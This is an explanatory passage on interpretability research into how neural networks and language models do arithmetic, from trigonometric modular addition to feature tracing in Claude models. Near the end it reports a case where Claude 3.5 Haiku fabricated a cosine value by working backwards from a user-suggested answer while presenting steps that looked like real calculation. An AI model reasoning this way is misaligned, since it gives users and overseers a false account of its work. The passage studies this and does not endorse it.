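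At 3.6 bits per parameter, the network could have stored the answers to all 12,769 sums several times over. Weight decay, which favours small parameter values during training, pushed it to find a method instead. In experiments without this kind of pressure, the networks did not grok.

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds numbers by adding angles. If P is the number at which counting starts again, the method has four steps:

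1. Choose a whole number k and set w = 360° × k / P. Represent a and b by the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb.
2. Combine them with the standard identities cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) and sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.
4. Repeat this for several values of k, add the scores and choose the answer with the highest total.

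Take P = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and k = 1, so that w is about 51.4°. The two angles are about 154.3° and 257.1°. The first has cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and the second has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. Step 2 gives

cos(wa + wb) = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62

sin(wa + wb) = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) ≈ 0.78

These are the cosine and sine of 51.4°, the angle that represents 1. The table shows each possible answer's score for k = 1, its score for k = 2, and the sum of the two.

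| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

The correct answer, 1, scores highest with k = 1 alone, but adding k = 2 makes its lead much larger. The extra values of k matter far more when P = 113, because for any single k some wrong answer scores 0.998. The network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

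The best evidence for this account comes from altering the network. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies that correspond to these values of k, accuracy fell to chance. Removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved performance. Replacing the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines also reduced its error on unseen sums.

Inspection also showed something that the accuracy scores had hidden. The trigonometric method developed gradually while accuracy on unseen sums was still low. The sudden jump came later, as training removed the memorised answers. For a time, the network therefore contained both a general method and a set of memorised answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise distinguishes a memorising circuit from a generalising one within the same network. (A circuit is a group of connected parts that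 together carry out a computation.)

This result may not hold for other networks, even those that learn the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changes to the training settings produced qualitatively different methods. But the experiment shows that a network with well under a million parameters can learn a general procedure instead of a list of answers.

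### Tracing larger models

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a similar mechanism for addition in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model about 35,000 times larger. The model represents each number as a position on several circles, and the position on each circle gives the remainder after division by a number such as 2, 5, 10 or 100.

To find the month six months after August, the model adds 8 and 6. It represents the sum on circles, one each for the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, which for 14 are 0, 4 and 4. The model then converts 14 to February. It uses the same mechanism for ordinary sums and days of the week. When Goodfire forced the circles to represent a different sum, the model named a different month. However, this took signals many times stronger than normal, and Goodfire calls its account "compelling, but incomplete".

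Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces answers by building an approximate copy of it from features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced how the features influenced one another, then tested this account by changing features in the original model. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

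The researchers also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The model used a learned association as well as working through the intermediate step, so recall and inference can both contribute to one answer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies a newer method, the Jacobian lens, to the Claude 4.5 models. The lens uses a matrix of derivatives (the same kind as in the Jacobian conjecture) to estimate which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce later. Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in the right order without writing any steps. The top-ranked word was 21 at first, then 42 about eight layers later, and finally 49.

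The lens also lets researchers change an unspoken step. When prompted for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, a model normally answered 8, but it answered 6 after they swapped "spider" for "ant" inside it. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, these swaps produced the intended answer 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The failures may mean that the lens misses part of the computation, or that the model sometimes reaches the answer in another way.

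Larger models don't necessarily use more systematic methods. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) cites several studies in which large language models used rules of thumb for particular ranges of numbers instead of carrying digits from right to left. The small multiplication network it describes did learn an explicit representation of the carry. The difference probably arose because the small network's only task required learning a systematic carry and the large models' training data did not.

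A search found no published tracing of a research-level proof. Lindsey and colleagues obtained a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, most of them short. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people still have to do much of the labelling and grouping of features. A tracing graph usually explains one token, while a run on a hard problem can contain 100,000. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) reduces the work by tracing only selected sentences, such as those where the approach changes. For short calculations, tracing followed by an intervention is the strongest evidence of how a model reached its answer, but it provides no evidence yet about how models found the two disproofs.

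### Does the process matter if the answers are right?

For a single theorem, it mostly doesn't matter whether a model's written reasoning reflects its internal computation, as long as the result is reliable. Lean checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November, so the proof would stand even if Claude's chain of thought misrepresented how it found the argument.

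The process matters more for predicting what a model will do next. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, and told it that a person had got 4 as the answer. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. Tracing its internal computation showed that it divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine, although the written steps looked like an ordinary calculation. In a similar problem involving the square root of 0.64, it did the calculation properly.

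If this account was right, changing the suggested answer should change the result on the first problem but not the second, and that is what happened. Someone who had tested the model only with correct suggestions would have found it equally reliable on both problems.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) argues that a language model adding long numbers represents the carry as a continuous quantity and rounds it imprecisely. *Close enough?* (2026) explains that noise can then push the carry across a boundary and make a digit wrong by one. In 3,458 + 2,541, the last three digits add up to 999, just short of producing a carry, so a small error could turn 5,999 into 6,999. If this account is right, mistakes should be most common in sums like this one. A test on randomly chosen sums would include few such cases and could make the model look more reliable than it is.

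So far, such predictions cover arithmetic and other short tasks. For research mathematics, repeating runs and altering problems are still better ways to predict when a model will fail. Sawin's analysis suggests that the unit distance construction does not extend to three dimensions. An account of how OpenAI's model works would be much more convincing if it predicted, before anyone ran the model on the three-dimensional problem, where the attempt would fail.
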